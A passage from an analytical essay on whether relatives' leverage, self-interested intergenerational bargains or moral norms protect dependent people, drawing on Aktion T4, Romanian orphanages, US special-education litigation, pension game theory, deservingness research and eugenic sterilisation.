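The Nazi killing of disabled people tests whether relatives' power protects dependants, because the government set out to kill people whose relatives were still alive and, in many cases, still useful to it. *Six Values Never to Silence* recounts that Hitler secretly authorised the programme in October 1939 and that its officials disguised the deaths as natural. The programme was later called Aktion T4, after the address of its Berlin headquarters. Most of the victims were Germans and Austrians with disabilities or mental illnesses, according to *The Holocaust, medicine and becoming a physician*, and the state had already sterilised many such people by force.

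Officials in Berlin chose the victims from forms on which institutions reported what work each patient could do and whether anyone visited regularly. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff gassed just over 70,000 people at six killing centres. Doctors and nurses killed many others elsewhere, including children in special hospital wards. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide* gives a total of about 275,000, the figure from the Nuremberg tribunal, and other estimates range from roughly 200,000 to 300,000.

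The same review describes one of the earliest known cases, in which a father who should have acted on behalf of his severely disabled child instead wrote to Hitler asking for the child's death.

Other families did not know what was happening until too late. They received an urn and a letter of condolence with an invented cause of death. Some were careless, such as appendicitis in a man whose appendix had been removed years before. Relatives compared letters, and people who lived near the killing centres saw the buses arrive full and leave empty. In Vienna the deaths were common knowledge by September 1940 and led to public protests, according to *Response to ‘Non-complicit’*, an article on the Viennese doctor Hans Asperger. That November the Nazi Party's newspaper printed a denial that anyone was poisoning or gassing patients.

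Several clergymen complained to ministers in private. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit. He called the victims neighbours, brothers and sisters, and warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could also kill his listeners once they were old, or soldiers who came home as invalids. People copied the text and passed it around all over Germany, and *Euthanasia tactics* describes it as the breakthrough in exposing the programme. On 24 August, three weeks after the sermon, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients.

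Historians disagree about why. Some credit the protests, especially by the churches. The regime had invaded the Soviet Union two months earlier and wanted no trouble at home. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang von Galen, but Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would then lose the support of the bishop's region for the rest of the war. Henry Friedlander gave less weight to the churches and more to the loss of secrecy and the general unease that followed. Other historians doubt that the public had much influence. The planners had aimed to kill about 70,000 people and had just done so, and the programme's staff had skills that the regime soon used in the death camps in occupied Poland.

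The target cannot fully explain the halt, because the killing went on. Hitler's order to stop did not cover the children's wards, and doctors and nurses at ordinary hospitals starved adult patients or gave them lethal drugs until 1945. At Spiegelgrund, a children's institution in Vienna, 30 patients had died by late June 1941 and 71 by late October. Transfers there from the city's children's clinic rose sharply after the halt.

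The change of method suggests that publicity did matter. Gassing involved buses, smoking chimneys and thousands of death notices from the same few places. A slow death in a local hospital looked much more like an ordinary wartime death, and relatives had less to compare. Families and clergy seem to have made it harder for the regime to kill in ways that people noticed, but they did not stop the killing.

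They had this much influence partly because the regime needed soldiers and factory workers from German families and could not risk losing the loyalty of a whole Catholic region. Jewish patients had no such protection. The regime was persecuting their relatives as well, and von Galen said far less about the value of Jewish lives. From 1940 the programme gave priority to killing Jewish psychiatric patients.

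### Children with nobody outside

Romania's orphanages show what can happen when dependants have no proxy. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and many families who could not support another child left one with the state. Most of the children in the orphanages therefore had living parents, but these parents were often poor, far away and out of touch, and even a devoted mother could not vote out a dictatorship. When the regime fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in institutions.

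The children had a bed and food, but very little else. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes how each carer in such institutions typically looks after many children, who spend long periods alone on a rigid timetable.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, measured how much difference a family made. Researchers recruited 136 children, on average 22 months old, from all six of the city's institutions for young children. They drew names from a hat to place half of the children with foster families they had found and trained, while the other half stayed in ordinary care. They also compared both groups with 72 children who had always lived with their own families. Because the institutionalised children were assigned at random, any later difference between their two groups was probably due to foster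 care and not to, say, foster parents picking the healthiest babies.

By the age of four and a half, the children who had stayed in an institution had an average IQ of about 73. The foster children averaged 81, and those who had never lived in an institution averaged 109. Foster care helped, but the children did not catch up. *Early stress exposure* says the results suggest that leaving early mattered most. Some benefits lasted for years. At the 12-year follow-up, brain activity had become more normal among the children placed in foster care, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports an emotional benefit at sixteen.

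*Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* explains that the researchers let the authorities move children at any time. Some children who began in ordinary care later went to live with families, which probably makes the benefit of foster care look smaller than it was. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers also excluded children with genetic syndromes, foetal alcohol syndrome or unusually large or small heads. The trial therefore can't show how much a family would have helped the most severely disabled children, who often lived in the worst places.

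The trial also does not measure political leverage. A child chosen at random gained somebody to hold her and talk to her, but not somebody who could put pressure on a minister. The results show how much a child loses when officials supply food and shelter but nobody is attached to her. Ministry officials, who can count beds and meals, can easily overlook that loss.

Political pressure for these children came mostly from abroad. Foreign journalists filmed the orphanages after 1989, and strangers sent money and complained. The children then gained an ally in the European Union, which could withhold the membership Romania wanted and made reform of the children's homes a condition of progress with its application. Romania moved many children out of institutions in the years that followed.

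### American parents go to court

Disabled American children in the 1950s and 1960s had no more power of their own than Romanian orphans, and many public schools refused to teach them. But unlike the orphans, some had parents who were organised. In 1953 the Association for Retarded Children ("retarded" was then the standard term for intellectually disabled) published an "Education Bill of Rights". It claimed that every child had a right to education suited to his or her needs, according to the State of Minnesota's *Special Education*.

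Pennsylvania's law allowed schools to turn away children they classed as "uneducable and untrainable". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *PARC v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* describes another rule, which excluded children who had not reached a mental age of five by age eight. Children who learned slowly therefore got less teaching than faster learners, or none.

In January 1971 Pennsylvania's parents' association sued the state in federal court. Twelve children joined the case, "suing by their parents", as their lawyer, Gilhool, wrote in *The Uses of Litigation*. (The Embryo Project Encyclopedia gives the number as fourteen families.) The state gave in after hearing the parents' expert witnesses. In October the court approved a settlement that declared several state laws unconstitutional and required Pennsylvania to assess all children with intellectual disabilities and find them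 a school place.

The parents had also sued on behalf of every other excluded child in the state, so a boy in an institution whose family never visited gained the same right to schooling as their own children. This is a great advantage of winning a general rule, since a father who only persuades a headmistress to admit his son doesn't get other excluded children into school.

Parents elsewhere were also pressing for special education. *The Legislative and Litigation History of Special Education* (Martin, Martin and Terman) reports that 45 state legislatures passed laws to require, encourage or fund it between the mid-1960s and 1975. Congress passed the Education for All Handicapped Children Act in 1975. The Public Interest Law Center, which brought the Pennsylvania case, traces many of the act's safeguards to the 1971 settlement.

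Parents still had to watch whether schools obeyed the law. A year after the act passed, the centre sued Philadelphia's school district to make it comply. That case did not reach trial until June 1981, by which time a child who had been eight when the first case began was an adult.

Comparing Pennsylvania with Romania cannot isolate what the parents contributed. The United States was far richer, its judges were independent, and the civil rights movement had already persuaded many people that schools should not exclude children. But all of this was also true in 1965, when Pennsylvania still turned these children away. Parents had to notice the exclusion and work for years before those advantages got the children into school.

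### The British disability benefit dispute of 2025

In March 2025 the British government announced cuts to disability benefits that it expected to save about £5 billion a year by the end of the decade. It planned stricter rules for the personal independence payment, which helps disabled people with extra costs whether or not they work. These rules would have denied the payment's main component to about 800,000 people by 2029–30, including about 370,000 who already received it. The government also planned to cut the extra amount that universal credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, pays to those whose health limits their ability to work.

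Disabled people campaigned against the cuts themselves, so some of the leverage was their own, but they needed members of Parliament to act for them. More than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop the bill, easily enough to defeat their own government despite its majority of about 165. Many of these MPs had heard from frightened constituents and their families. In late June ministers promised that current recipients of the personal independence payment would not lose it under the new rules, but many of the rebels were not satisfied. On 1 July, during the debate and less than two hours before the vote, the government dropped the stricter rules altogether and left the matter to a review.

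Parliament passed the universal credit cut. From April 2026 most new claimants get about £50 a week for their health condition, instead of £97 under the old rules. Existing claimants keep the higher rate, as do people who are terminally ill or have the most severe lifelong conditions. The government also raised the basic rate of universal credit, which made the bill easier to support. The government expected around 730,000 future claimants to lose an average of £3,000 a year.

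The MPs may have thought this cut more reasonable than the other, but it was also much harder to organise against, because hardly anyone knew it would affect them. People who already received the higher rate had no reason to worry once ministers promised to protect them. A woman who would injure her back in 2028 did not know that in 2025, so neither she nor her sister had a reason to write to her MP.

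## Support given because everyone expects to need it later

People know that they might one day be too ill to work, and that with luck they will grow old. This gives them a reason to want decent support for sick and old people, even if they care nothing for the people who use it now.

It is hard to turn this reason into a bargain. *An exact consumption-loan model of interest with or without the social contrivance of money* (Samuelson, 1958) shows why, using what economists call an *overlapping-generations model*. In the simplest version, people live for two periods. They work in the first and are too old to work in the second, so there are always both workers and old people alive. Workers can't store what they earn for their old age. They would give up some of it now in return for support later, but they have nobody to trade with. The old people who need help now will be dead by then, and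 the workers who could return the help haven't been born yet.

In *Charity* (1975), Hammond treated support for the old as a game that each generation plays in turn. Rangel explains in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (2003) that selfish players of this "Pension Game" can keep support going forever if each generation supports the old who supported their own elders and gives nothing to those who didn't. A worker who refuses to pay is then better off now but gets no support in old age.

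### A worked example

Suppose that a worker earns 10 and will have only 1 in old age, perhaps from a vegetable garden. The rule asks her to give 3 to the old and promises her 3 from the next workers when her turn comes. Her lifetime utility is

*U* = ln(consumption when young) + *b* × ln(consumption when old)

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, so 3 units matter much more to someone who has 1 than to someone who has 7. The number *b* is the weight she gives to her old age. It is 1 if she cares about her old age as much as her youth, and lower if she is impatient or doubts that she will live that long.

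| What happens | Consumption when young | Consumption when old | Utility if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays and later gets support | 7 | 4 | 3.33 |
| She refuses and later gets nothing | 10 | 1 | 2.30 |
| She refuses but gets support anyway | 10 | 4 | 3.69 |
| She pays but later gets nothing | 7 | 1 | 1.95 |

If later workers keep to the rule, she has to choose between the first two rows, and she does better to pay. Because ln 1 is zero, paying wins as long as ln 7 + *b* × ln 4 is greater than ln 10, which means that *b* must be above about 0.26. A soldier who gives himself one chance in five of reaching old age has a *b* of 0.2 at most, so he would refuse. For anyone who will never grow old, *b* is zero and the payment is simply a loss. (Whether AI systems would have anything like old age to fear is a separate question.)

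The old people in this game can't punish a worker who refuses to support them, but the next generation of workers can, by withholding support from her when she is old. Those workers needn't care about the old people she neglected. They save money by refusing her, and they aren't punished for it later because the rule allows it.

### How the bargain fails

If everybody knows which generation will be the last, workers have no selfish reason to pay today, even if the end is ten generations off. The last workers will have nobody to support them in old age, so they will refuse to pay. The workers before them can see this coming, so they will refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation back to the present. An uncertain end does much less damage. With *b* at 1, a worker will still pay if she thinks she has a better than 26 percent chance of getting support in her turn.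 The last generation here means the last whose workers earn anything they could hand over, which need not be the last people alive.

The bargain may also never begin. If a worker expects nothing from the next generation, she gets 1.95 by paying and 2.30 by refusing, so she refuses. Everyone else reasons the same way, and their low expectations prove correct. Game theorists call each of these self-confirming patterns an *equilibrium*, and this game has a great many. With *b* at 1, any transfer up to 9 leaves workers at least as well off as no arrangement, and 4.5 is best for them. Rangel says game theory has no fully satisfactory way to predict which equilibrium a society will reach.

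This matters for whether norms have an effect of their own. Two societies could have the same incomes, preferences and ability to withhold support, yet old people could eat well in one and go hungry in the other because workers expect different things of each other. Leverage is equal, so the shared expectation makes the difference. But it is a norm only in a thin sense, because nobody has to think it right and selfish people will follow it only while it benefits them.

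Workers also have to know a good deal of history. Suppose that Anna refuses to support her elders. Under the rule, Ben, a worker in the next generation, should give Anna nothing, and he should not lose his own support for it. But if Clara, in the generation after his, can see only that Ben gave nothing and not why, she will think he broke the rule and refuse to support him too. Ben would then do better to support Anna. Anna can foresee this, so she keeps her 10, still gets 3 from Ben, and ends up with a payoff of 3.69. Everyone else can reason the same way, and soon nobody supports their elders.

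Rangel cites a proof by the economist Venkataraman Bhaskar that if each generation can observe only a fixed number of its predecessors, the only equilibrium without random choices is one where nobody cooperates. Written laws and public accounts probably help real societies with this problem, because a worker can look up whether somebody broke the rule without reconstructing a century of payments.

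### Why workers might keep a pension they would not have chosen

The example doesn't hold for real workers, because they can save. If earnings and the number of workers stay constant, a young worker should prefer to put her 3 in a bank at any positive rate of interest, because she will get back more than the 3 that the next generation would give her.

Rangel's version with voting shows how a pension could survive anyway. Suppose people live for nine decades: two as children, five as workers and two as retirees. Each worker pays a tax of 10 per decade, which is enough to give each retiree 25 per decade, and savings earn 3 percent a year. In present value, a worker in her forties still has about 23 to pay and about 18 to collect, so she would vote to abolish the pension. A worker in her fifties has about 17 to pay and 24 to collect, so she would vote to keep it. Abolishing it would not return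 the taxes she has already paid. Four of the seven voting age groups, those from the fifties to the eighties, therefore support the pension.

The deciding votes come from people who have not retired yet. Even those who don't care about current pensioners have a reason to keep the pension, because they believe that if they vote it down, they won't receive it themselves. The economist Henning Bohn calculated that, from self-interest alone, American Social Security was worth keeping for voters at or above the median age but not for young voters. Retirees therefore don't have to outvote all the workers, because many older workers also benefit from keeping the pension.

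### Disability in later life

A young worker can also see disability benefits as insurance, even if she is healthy and doesn't expect to become disabled. Maleh, Yaw and Bosley (2026), in *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers Who Attain Age 20*, estimate for the US Social Security Administration that an insured worker who turns 20 in 2026 has a 24 percent chance of becoming disabled before normal retirement age. The risk is about the same for men and women. Earlier editions put it at 25 percent (Maleh and Bosley 2023) and 23 percent (Maleh and Bosley 2024).

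Imagine 100 workers who would each earn 10, except that 24 of them will become disabled and have only 1. If each of the other 76 pays 2, the disabled workers get about 6.3 each. A worker who does not yet know which group she will be in has an expected utility of 1.75 without the scheme and 2.06 with it, so she should join. (The example squeezes a working life into one moment, whereas most people who become disabled earn for some years first.)

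The scheme does not appeal to anyone who thinks her own risk is below about 10 percent. A fit accountant with a reassuring medical report might reasonably want to leave, while a roofer would stay. Each low-risk worker who leaves makes the scheme more expensive for those who remain, which is a good practical reason for governments to make membership compulsory.

Unlike pensions, disability insurance doesn't depend on an unborn generation, because the people who pay and the people who collect are alive at the same time. But once everybody knows who has been unlucky, the healthy would save money by breaking the agreement. Some of them will keep it because they could still fall ill, but that reason is weak for a healthy worker a month from retirement, who has almost nothing left to insure.

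The rules of the main American disability insurance scheme fit a bargain among workers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)*, a worker must have held jobs covered by Social Security for about a quarter of her adult life, and for at least five of the ten years before she became disabled. Younger workers may qualify with less. A roofer disabled by a fall at 45 will usually have worked long enough to qualify, but a woman with a profound intellectual disability who has never had a job can't qualify on her own record.

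Someone who has been disabled from birth and has never worked may still get an income. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) covers some children of insured workers, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) requires no work record, though it is means-tested and usually pays less. Taxpayers' concern for their own future can't explain why SSI supports people disabled from birth, but it may help to explain why SSDI is more generous. It would also explain New Zealand's higher payments to retirees, since nearly every voter expects to grow old.

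### Children and the direction of time

Workers who pay for pensions may collect one themselves later, but they will never again be young enough for the nursery places they also pay for.

Rangel calls spending on older generations a *backward* intergenerational good and spending on later generations a *forward* one. He shows that selfish people can sustain the backward kind on its own, but not the forward kind. If a selfish worker refuses to pay for schools, the next generation can't punish her by taking back the schooling she received thirty years ago. It could refuse to educate its own children in protest, but she wouldn't mind.

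Rangel's solution is to enforce spending on children with the same threat that keeps pensions going. Under a stricter rule, workers support the old only if those old people supported their own elders *and* paid for schools. If schools cost the worker who earns 10 another 2 on top of the 3 she gives to the old, she has 5 when young and 4 when old, for a utility of 3.00. She would get only 2.30 by refusing to pay for either. She would pay up to 4.5 for schools before refusal became the better choice, but without the pension she would pay nothing. Rangel's earlier version of the paper (2000) describes this link between pensions and schools as a social norm.

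The limit of 4.5 depends only on what the adult has to lose, so it would be the same whether schooling doubled children's productivity or didn't help them at all. Selfish voters might therefore fund a cheap programme that helps children a little and reject an expensive one that would help them much more.

An ageing electorate can help children in this model, though people usually fear the opposite. In the example with nine decades of life, people in their eighties vote against schools because they won't live to collect another pension. People under fifty would rather lose the pension, so the threat of losing it doesn't persuade them to support schools. Voters in their fifties, sixties and seventies support schools as long as the school tax is small enough. They make up only three of the seven voting age groups, but if everyone over fifty is twice as likely to vote as everyone under fifty,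 they cast six of every eleven votes, which is enough to fund the schools.

Guaranteed pensions have the opposite effect. If a constitution guarantees the worker her 3 in old age whether or not she pays for schools, she gets 3.00 if she pays and 3.33 if she refuses, so she refuses. A law that makes the old more secure can therefore remove the only selfish reason to look after the young. Private savings accounts would do the same if governments could not touch them, because nobody's retirement income would depend on what later voters did.

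All of this assumes that adults don't care about children, but Rangel accepts that parents love their children and that voters care about the future of humanity. If adults want children to be educated, they will pay for some schooling without any threat, perhaps as far as high school, and the link with pensions is needed only to get them to pay for more. If they care about the welfare of all their descendants as much as their own, the problem disappears.

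The evidence for the link is thin. Rangel himself observes that people don't seem to connect Social Security with the environment, another of his forward goods, in public debate. Politicians rarely propose cutting a generation's pensions because it neglected its schools. He thinks such links are more likely within families, where parents can see that how they treat their children may affect how their children later treat them. For governments, he suggests a constitutional rule requiring some minimum spending on future generations for each dollar spent on the elderly, which would be unnecessary if voters already made the connection.

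### Education as a loan

Boldrin and Montes (2004), in *The Intergenerational State*, connect schools with pensions in another way. A young person can rarely borrow enough against her future earnings to pay for her whole education. A middle-aged saver might like to buy a small share of what today's pupils will earn, and both would gain from the trade, but nobody sells such shares.

The state can make the trade for them. It taxes middle-aged people to pay for schools, which is in effect a loan to the pupils. When the pupils grow up, they repay it through a tax that funds the lenders' pensions. Suppose a generation pays £50,000 a head for schools and the market interest rate is 3 percent. Thirty years later, its former pupils owe it about £121,000 a head in pensions. By then they are also lending to the next generation by paying for its schools.

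Boldrin and Montes argue that funding schools without pensions would work less well than funding both. Middle-aged people would in effect lend the young money for their education but get no pension as repayment, so they would save too much in other ways to make up for it. The first generations to pay would also be worse off than if a proper market for educational loans existed.

Boldrin and Montes used a household survey from 1990–91 to measure how close Spain came to this ideal. They calculated two implicit interest rates: the rate people pay on their schooling through pension contributions, and the rate they receive on their education taxes through their pensions. In the ideal scheme, both equal the market rate. The table leaves out economic growth, and its last two rows are for people born in 1990.

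| Assumption | Rate paid on schooling | Rate received through pensions |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays as it was in 1990 | 4.26% | 4.24% |
| The population changes as forecast, and spending per person at each age stays fixed | 6.06% | 6.89% |
| The population changes as forecast, and taxes per person at each age stay fixed | 3.00% | 2.20% |

The close match in the first row depends on an unchanging population. Spaniards who were 16 in 1990 would receive 6.31 percent if the government kept spending fixed and 2.19 percent if it kept taxes fixed. Boldrin and Montes (2009), in *Assessing the efficiency of public education and pensions*, conclude that the Spanish system was far from efficient once they took demographic change into account.

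Even a perfect match would not show that voters had made or understood this bargain. Boldrin and Montes call their analysis "essentially normative", meaning it describes how a state should arrange these payments. They know of no country whose laws follow the principle. Pensions usually depend in some way on a person's past contributions, but never on how much she paid towards other people's schooling.

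The link between pensions and school funding also doesn't have to be permanent. *Optimal Intergenerational Transfers* finds that once education reaches the level that a complete credit market would provide, the best policy is to phase pensions out. *The Intergenerational Welfare State* (2013) reaches a similar result when one generation's education also benefits the next. Both papers describe a government that cares about the welfare of every generation, whereas Rangel's selfish voters would stop paying for schools as soon as pensions ended.

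### People whom self-interest does not reach

In Boldrin and Montes's scheme, a child is a good investment if she will grow up to earn money and pay pension contributions. A six-year-old with a fatal illness or a boy with a profound intellectual disability will not. Pennsylvania's old rule that schools could turn away "uneducable" children would make sense to an investor who cared only about returns. In 1971, a lawsuit by their parents got these children into school, although they were no better an investment than before.

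Parents can extend insurance to some people who could never buy it for themselves. The 2026 actuarial tables give a young insured worker a 13 percent chance of dying before retirement age. The Social Security Administration's *Fact Sheet on the Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance Program* estimates that about 96 percent of people aged 20 to 49 who worked in covered jobs in 2025 had earned protection for any children they might leave behind. Similarly, a couple hoping for a baby might favour good services for disabled children in case they have one. But these parents want the cover because they love their children. A purely selfish father wouldn't care what happened to his daughter after his death. A man of 60 whose children are healthy and grown up has little reason of this kind to pay for other people's children.

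People who did not know whether they would be born disabled might well agree to insure one another. Real taxpayers already know, so this thought experiment is a moral argument for support, not an account of their self-interest.

Rangel's game could in principle protect a woman who has been disabled from birth. The threat to withhold pensions can enforce forward spending regardless of its benefits, so workers could refuse to support any old people who had neglected her. Selfish workers would then pay for her care to secure their own pensions. But the same threat could enforce almost any affordable condition, such as paying for statues, so the game doesn't explain why a society would choose a condition that includes her.

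## Moral norms about who deserves help

A society might look after a woman disabled from birth because most of its members think it right to help someone who needs a lot of help and isn't to blame for needing it. Social scientists call the public's judgements about who ought to get help judgements of *deservingness*. These judgements could protect people who would be left out of any bargain based on self-interest.

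The sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria that people use to judge who deserves help: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need. The table applies them, very roughly, to three invented people.

| Criterion | What people ask | Woman disabled from birth | Retired bus driver | Healthy unemployed man of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Is it their own fault? | Clearly not | No, everyone ages | Perhaps |
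| Attitude | Are they grateful and cooperative? | Hardly applies | Usually | Many people doubt it |
| Reciprocity | Have they given something back, or will they? | No | Yes, for forty years | A little, and perhaps more later |
| Identity | Are they one of us? | Usually | Usually | Depends on who he is |
| Need | How badly do they need help? | Very badly | Moderately | Moderately |

Surveys suggest that the public would rank the woman above the unemployed man, even though he has at least paid some tax, so reciprocity does not seem to matter most. Van Oorschot (2006) found that Europeans considered old people the most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, then unemployed people, and then immigrants. Most later surveys have found the same order.

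The public sees sick people as far more deserving of help than unemployed people, though neither group has much political power. This comparison is better evidence of a moral norm than the ranking of older people above immigrants. That ranking may reflect political power, since older people vote in large numbers and many immigrants can't vote at all.

People also distinguish between disabilities. When researchers described invented claimants to people in Norway and Britain, respondents thought wheelchair users the most deserving and people with asthma the least, with people who had back pain or depression in between. Their judgments also depended a good deal on whether the claimant seemed to blame and whether a doctor had confirmed the condition. Work history mattered much less than it did for unemployed people.

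Van Oorschot found that Europeans attached more conditions to help in poorer countries, in countries with lower unemployment, and where people trusted each other and the state less. The unemployment result fits the earlier finding that losing a job hurts less where many others have lost theirs. But a comparison of a few dozen countries can't establish a cause. The number of conditions had no relation to how much a country spent on welfare or what type of welfare system it had. So these norms may help explain who gets help first within a country, but they don't explain why some countries are so much more generous than others.

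### A quick judgement

People seem to judge who deserves help without much thought. Petersen (2014), in *Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping*, describes a rule of thumb by which people support help for recipients who are trying to get by on their own and oppose it for those who seem lazy.

Petersen (2012), in *Social Welfare as Small‐Scale Help*, tested whether people classify welfare recipients as either lazy or unlucky even when nobody asks them to. Participants learned about several recipients and later tried to recall who was who. Their mistakes are evidence of how they classify recipients, because anyone who uses these two categories will tend to confuse one unlucky person with another.

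Suppose there are four unlucky recipients and four lazy ones. A participant who mistakes an unlucky recipient for someone else could name any of the other seven, three of whom are unlucky. If mistakes were random, 43 percent of them would name another unlucky person. If 60 percent do, participants have been sorting people by luck. Petersen found this sorting in representative surveys in different countries, and among people with very different backgrounds and views.

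Lene Aarøe and Petersen later asked Americans and Danes whether a man on welfare should get help. When respondents knew nothing else about him, Danes were more supportive. But the difference between the countries almost disappeared once respondents read a couple of sentences about him. Respondents in both countries wanted to help him if he had hurt himself at work and was keen to return, but not if he was healthy and didn't want a job.

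Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues argue in *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare* that cues about whether someone deserves help work automatically, and affect people who know little about politics as much as people who know a lot. This helps someone with a profound disability, because her neighbours don't need a political theory to conclude that she should get help. It also makes public sympathy fragile, because a newspaper can weaken it by convincing readers that most disability claimants are faking, without changing anyone's values.

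The rule is not quite universal. *Who Cares If They Need Help?* finds that its influence depends on how strongly people believe that others in need should get help at all. In the experiment reported in *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, participants could give money they had earned to someone else. When they had clear information about the recipient's effort, most responded to both need and effort, but they differed in how much effort mattered to them. Choices about one's own money are stronger evidence than survey answers, though giving away a small sum is much easier than paying for somebody's care for fifty years.

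### Who has to work for Medicaid

A US law passed in July 2025 sorts people in much the same way. It requires many adults aged 19 to 64 on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, to spend at least 80 hours a month working, studying or volunteering. Most of them gained coverage when states expanded the programme. States must introduce the requirement by January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time.

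Children and people over 64 don't have to meet it. Among adults of working age, the law exempts pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or under, people who care for someone disabled, and veterans with a total disability. It also exempts anyone it classes as "medically frail", which includes people with physical or intellectual disabilities, serious illnesses, disabling mental disorders and addictions. Most of these exemptions match van Oorschot's criteria. Frail people can't help being unable to work, carers are already doing something useful, and veterans have done so in the past. (Native Americans are also exempt, which probably has more to do with their legal relationship to the federal government.)

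Leverage doesn't easily explain where Congress drew this line. A poor man with a severe mental illness is no more likely to vote than his healthy neighbour and has no more money to give to a campaign. Disability organisations and hospitals do lobby for him, so he may be better represented. Exempting him is also practical, since threatening a man who can't work won't get him to work. But a government that only wanted to save money could have dropped him from the programme, and his care probably costs more than his neighbour's.

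An exemption does little for people who can't prove they qualify. Arkansas introduced a similar work requirement for Medicaid in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost their coverage within months, before a judge stopped the policy. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed residents and found that over 95 percent of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had never heard of the rule or couldn't work out how to report their hours. These may be the people the public wanted to spare, but they lost their insurance because they didn't understand the system.

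### Care in prehistory

Archaeologists have found the remains of people who lived for years with serious disabilities long before there were states or elections. In 1989 excavators at Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain, dug up a piece of a child's skull. Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *The child who lived*, scanned the inner ear and found several malformations that would have caused severe hearing loss, poor balance and attacks of vertigo. Of the conditions they considered, only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations.

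The child was probably a Neanderthal and lived to at least six. Babies with Down syndrome often have weak muscles and find it hard to suckle, and they learn to walk late. Conde-Valverde and colleagues argue that the mother probably could not have cared for the child alone. They compare her with a chimpanzee whose eldest daughter helped her raise an infant with Down syndrome. The infant died at 23 months, after the daughter stopped helping.

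The bone's age is unknown because it came from a disturbed layer that also contained some later tools. A statistical comparison of the ear canals gave a 94 percent probability that the child was a Neanderthal. The diagnosis of Down syndrome is based on the shape of one ear, not on DNA. Still, six years would be a remarkably long life. *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals* reports that a search of DNA from 9,855 people found six new cases of Down syndrome and confirmed one already known. None of the seven lived past 16 months. Their early deaths aren't evidence of neglect, because Down syndrome often comes with heart defects that no parent could have treated at the time.

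Other skeletons belonged to adults, including a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq who lived for years with a withered arm and damage around one eye. A young man from Man Bac in Vietnam, who died about 4,000 years ago, was paralysed from adolescence and lived for roughly another decade. Somebody must have fed, washed and moved him all that time.

The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler objected in 1991 that compassion can't be inferred from bones. A man with one good arm may have looked after himself and done a lot for others. People may also keep somebody alive while treating him cruelly. Her objection is strong for the man at Shanidar but much weaker for the one at Man Bac, who could not have fed himself. It is also weaker for the child at Cova Negra, since every small child depends on adults.

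Archaeologists disagree about why people gave this care. Some think the carers expected the favour back, while Conde-Valverde and colleagues note that a young child can do very little to return it. But the group may have expected something from the mother. If she gathered food that everyone ate, others had a reason to help keep her child alive even if they cared nothing for the child. We can't tell from a piece of ear bone whether they helped because they needed the mother. The finds show that people sometimes supported those who could do little for them, but we don't know how often, because we have no count of the disabled children whom other groups left to die.

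### When old people became frail

Some societies with close families and respect for age have killed or abandoned old people. The anthropologist Anthony Glascock compared written accounts of several dozen non-industrial societies and found that about half of the societies sometimes hastened old people's deaths by killing them, leaving them behind, or giving them less food and care.

These societies usually distinguished between old people who could look after themselves and those who had become frail. A woman of 70 who could walk, cook and give advice might enjoy great respect. If she later lost her sight or could no longer walk, her own children might decide that her life should end, often openly and sometimes after discussing it with her.

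The practice was more common in nomadic societies that lived in harsh climates and had few ways of storing food. Settled farmers were more likely to support frail old people until they died. A grandmother who can't walk can stay at home in a farming village, but if a band has to walk twenty kilometres to the next water, two adults may have to carry her, and then they can't carry food or children.

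The frail old lost protection and the healthy old kept it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that people lose protection once nobody needs them. Frail old people were no more useful in farming villages. The most obvious difference there was in the resources needed to keep them alive. Norms can much more easily protect people whom nobody needs when doing so takes few resources, and the formula *P* = *f*(*L*, *N*) leaves those resources out.

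Old people in settled societies may also have had more leverage. An old farmer often owned the land that his sons hoped to inherit and could leave it to the son who treated him best, while an old hunter had nothing comparable. Because settled life both made care easier and gave old people more to bargain with, Glascock's comparison can't separate the two effects. It also relies on accounts from travellers, missionaries and anthropologists, some of whom were repeating stories about what people used to do.

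### Norms that turn against people

In the late nineteenth century, many educated people came to believe that society should stop "unfit" people from having children. They called this *eugenics*. Indiana passed the first American law for compulsory sterilisation in 1907, and more than thirty states eventually had one.

Virginia passed a law allowing forced sterilization in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, to test it in court. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. Officials classed her, her mother and her baby as "feebleminded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court decision that upheld the law by eight votes to one.

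Holmes also argued from reciprocity. The nation sometimes asked its best citizens to die in war, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who, in his view, already drained its strength. On this reasoning, someone who contributed nothing owed her body to people who contributed. The court also had its facts wrong. There is little reason to think that Buck had an intellectual disability, and her daughter later did well at school. Buck's lawyer had close ties to the institution and hardly defended her.

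American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. The people in these institutions had very little leverage in 1880 and very little in 1930, so a loss of leverage can't explain why states began to sterilise them. Taxpayers' wish to save money doesn't explain it very well either, because institutions were expensive in 1880 too. What had changed was mainly what doctors, officials and voters believed about heredity and the duties of the state. (Surgery had also become safer, which made the policy practical.)

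Moral norms about who deserves help may have an effect of their own, but that effect can be terrible. The Nazi killing of disabled patients drew on the idea that some lives were a burden to others.

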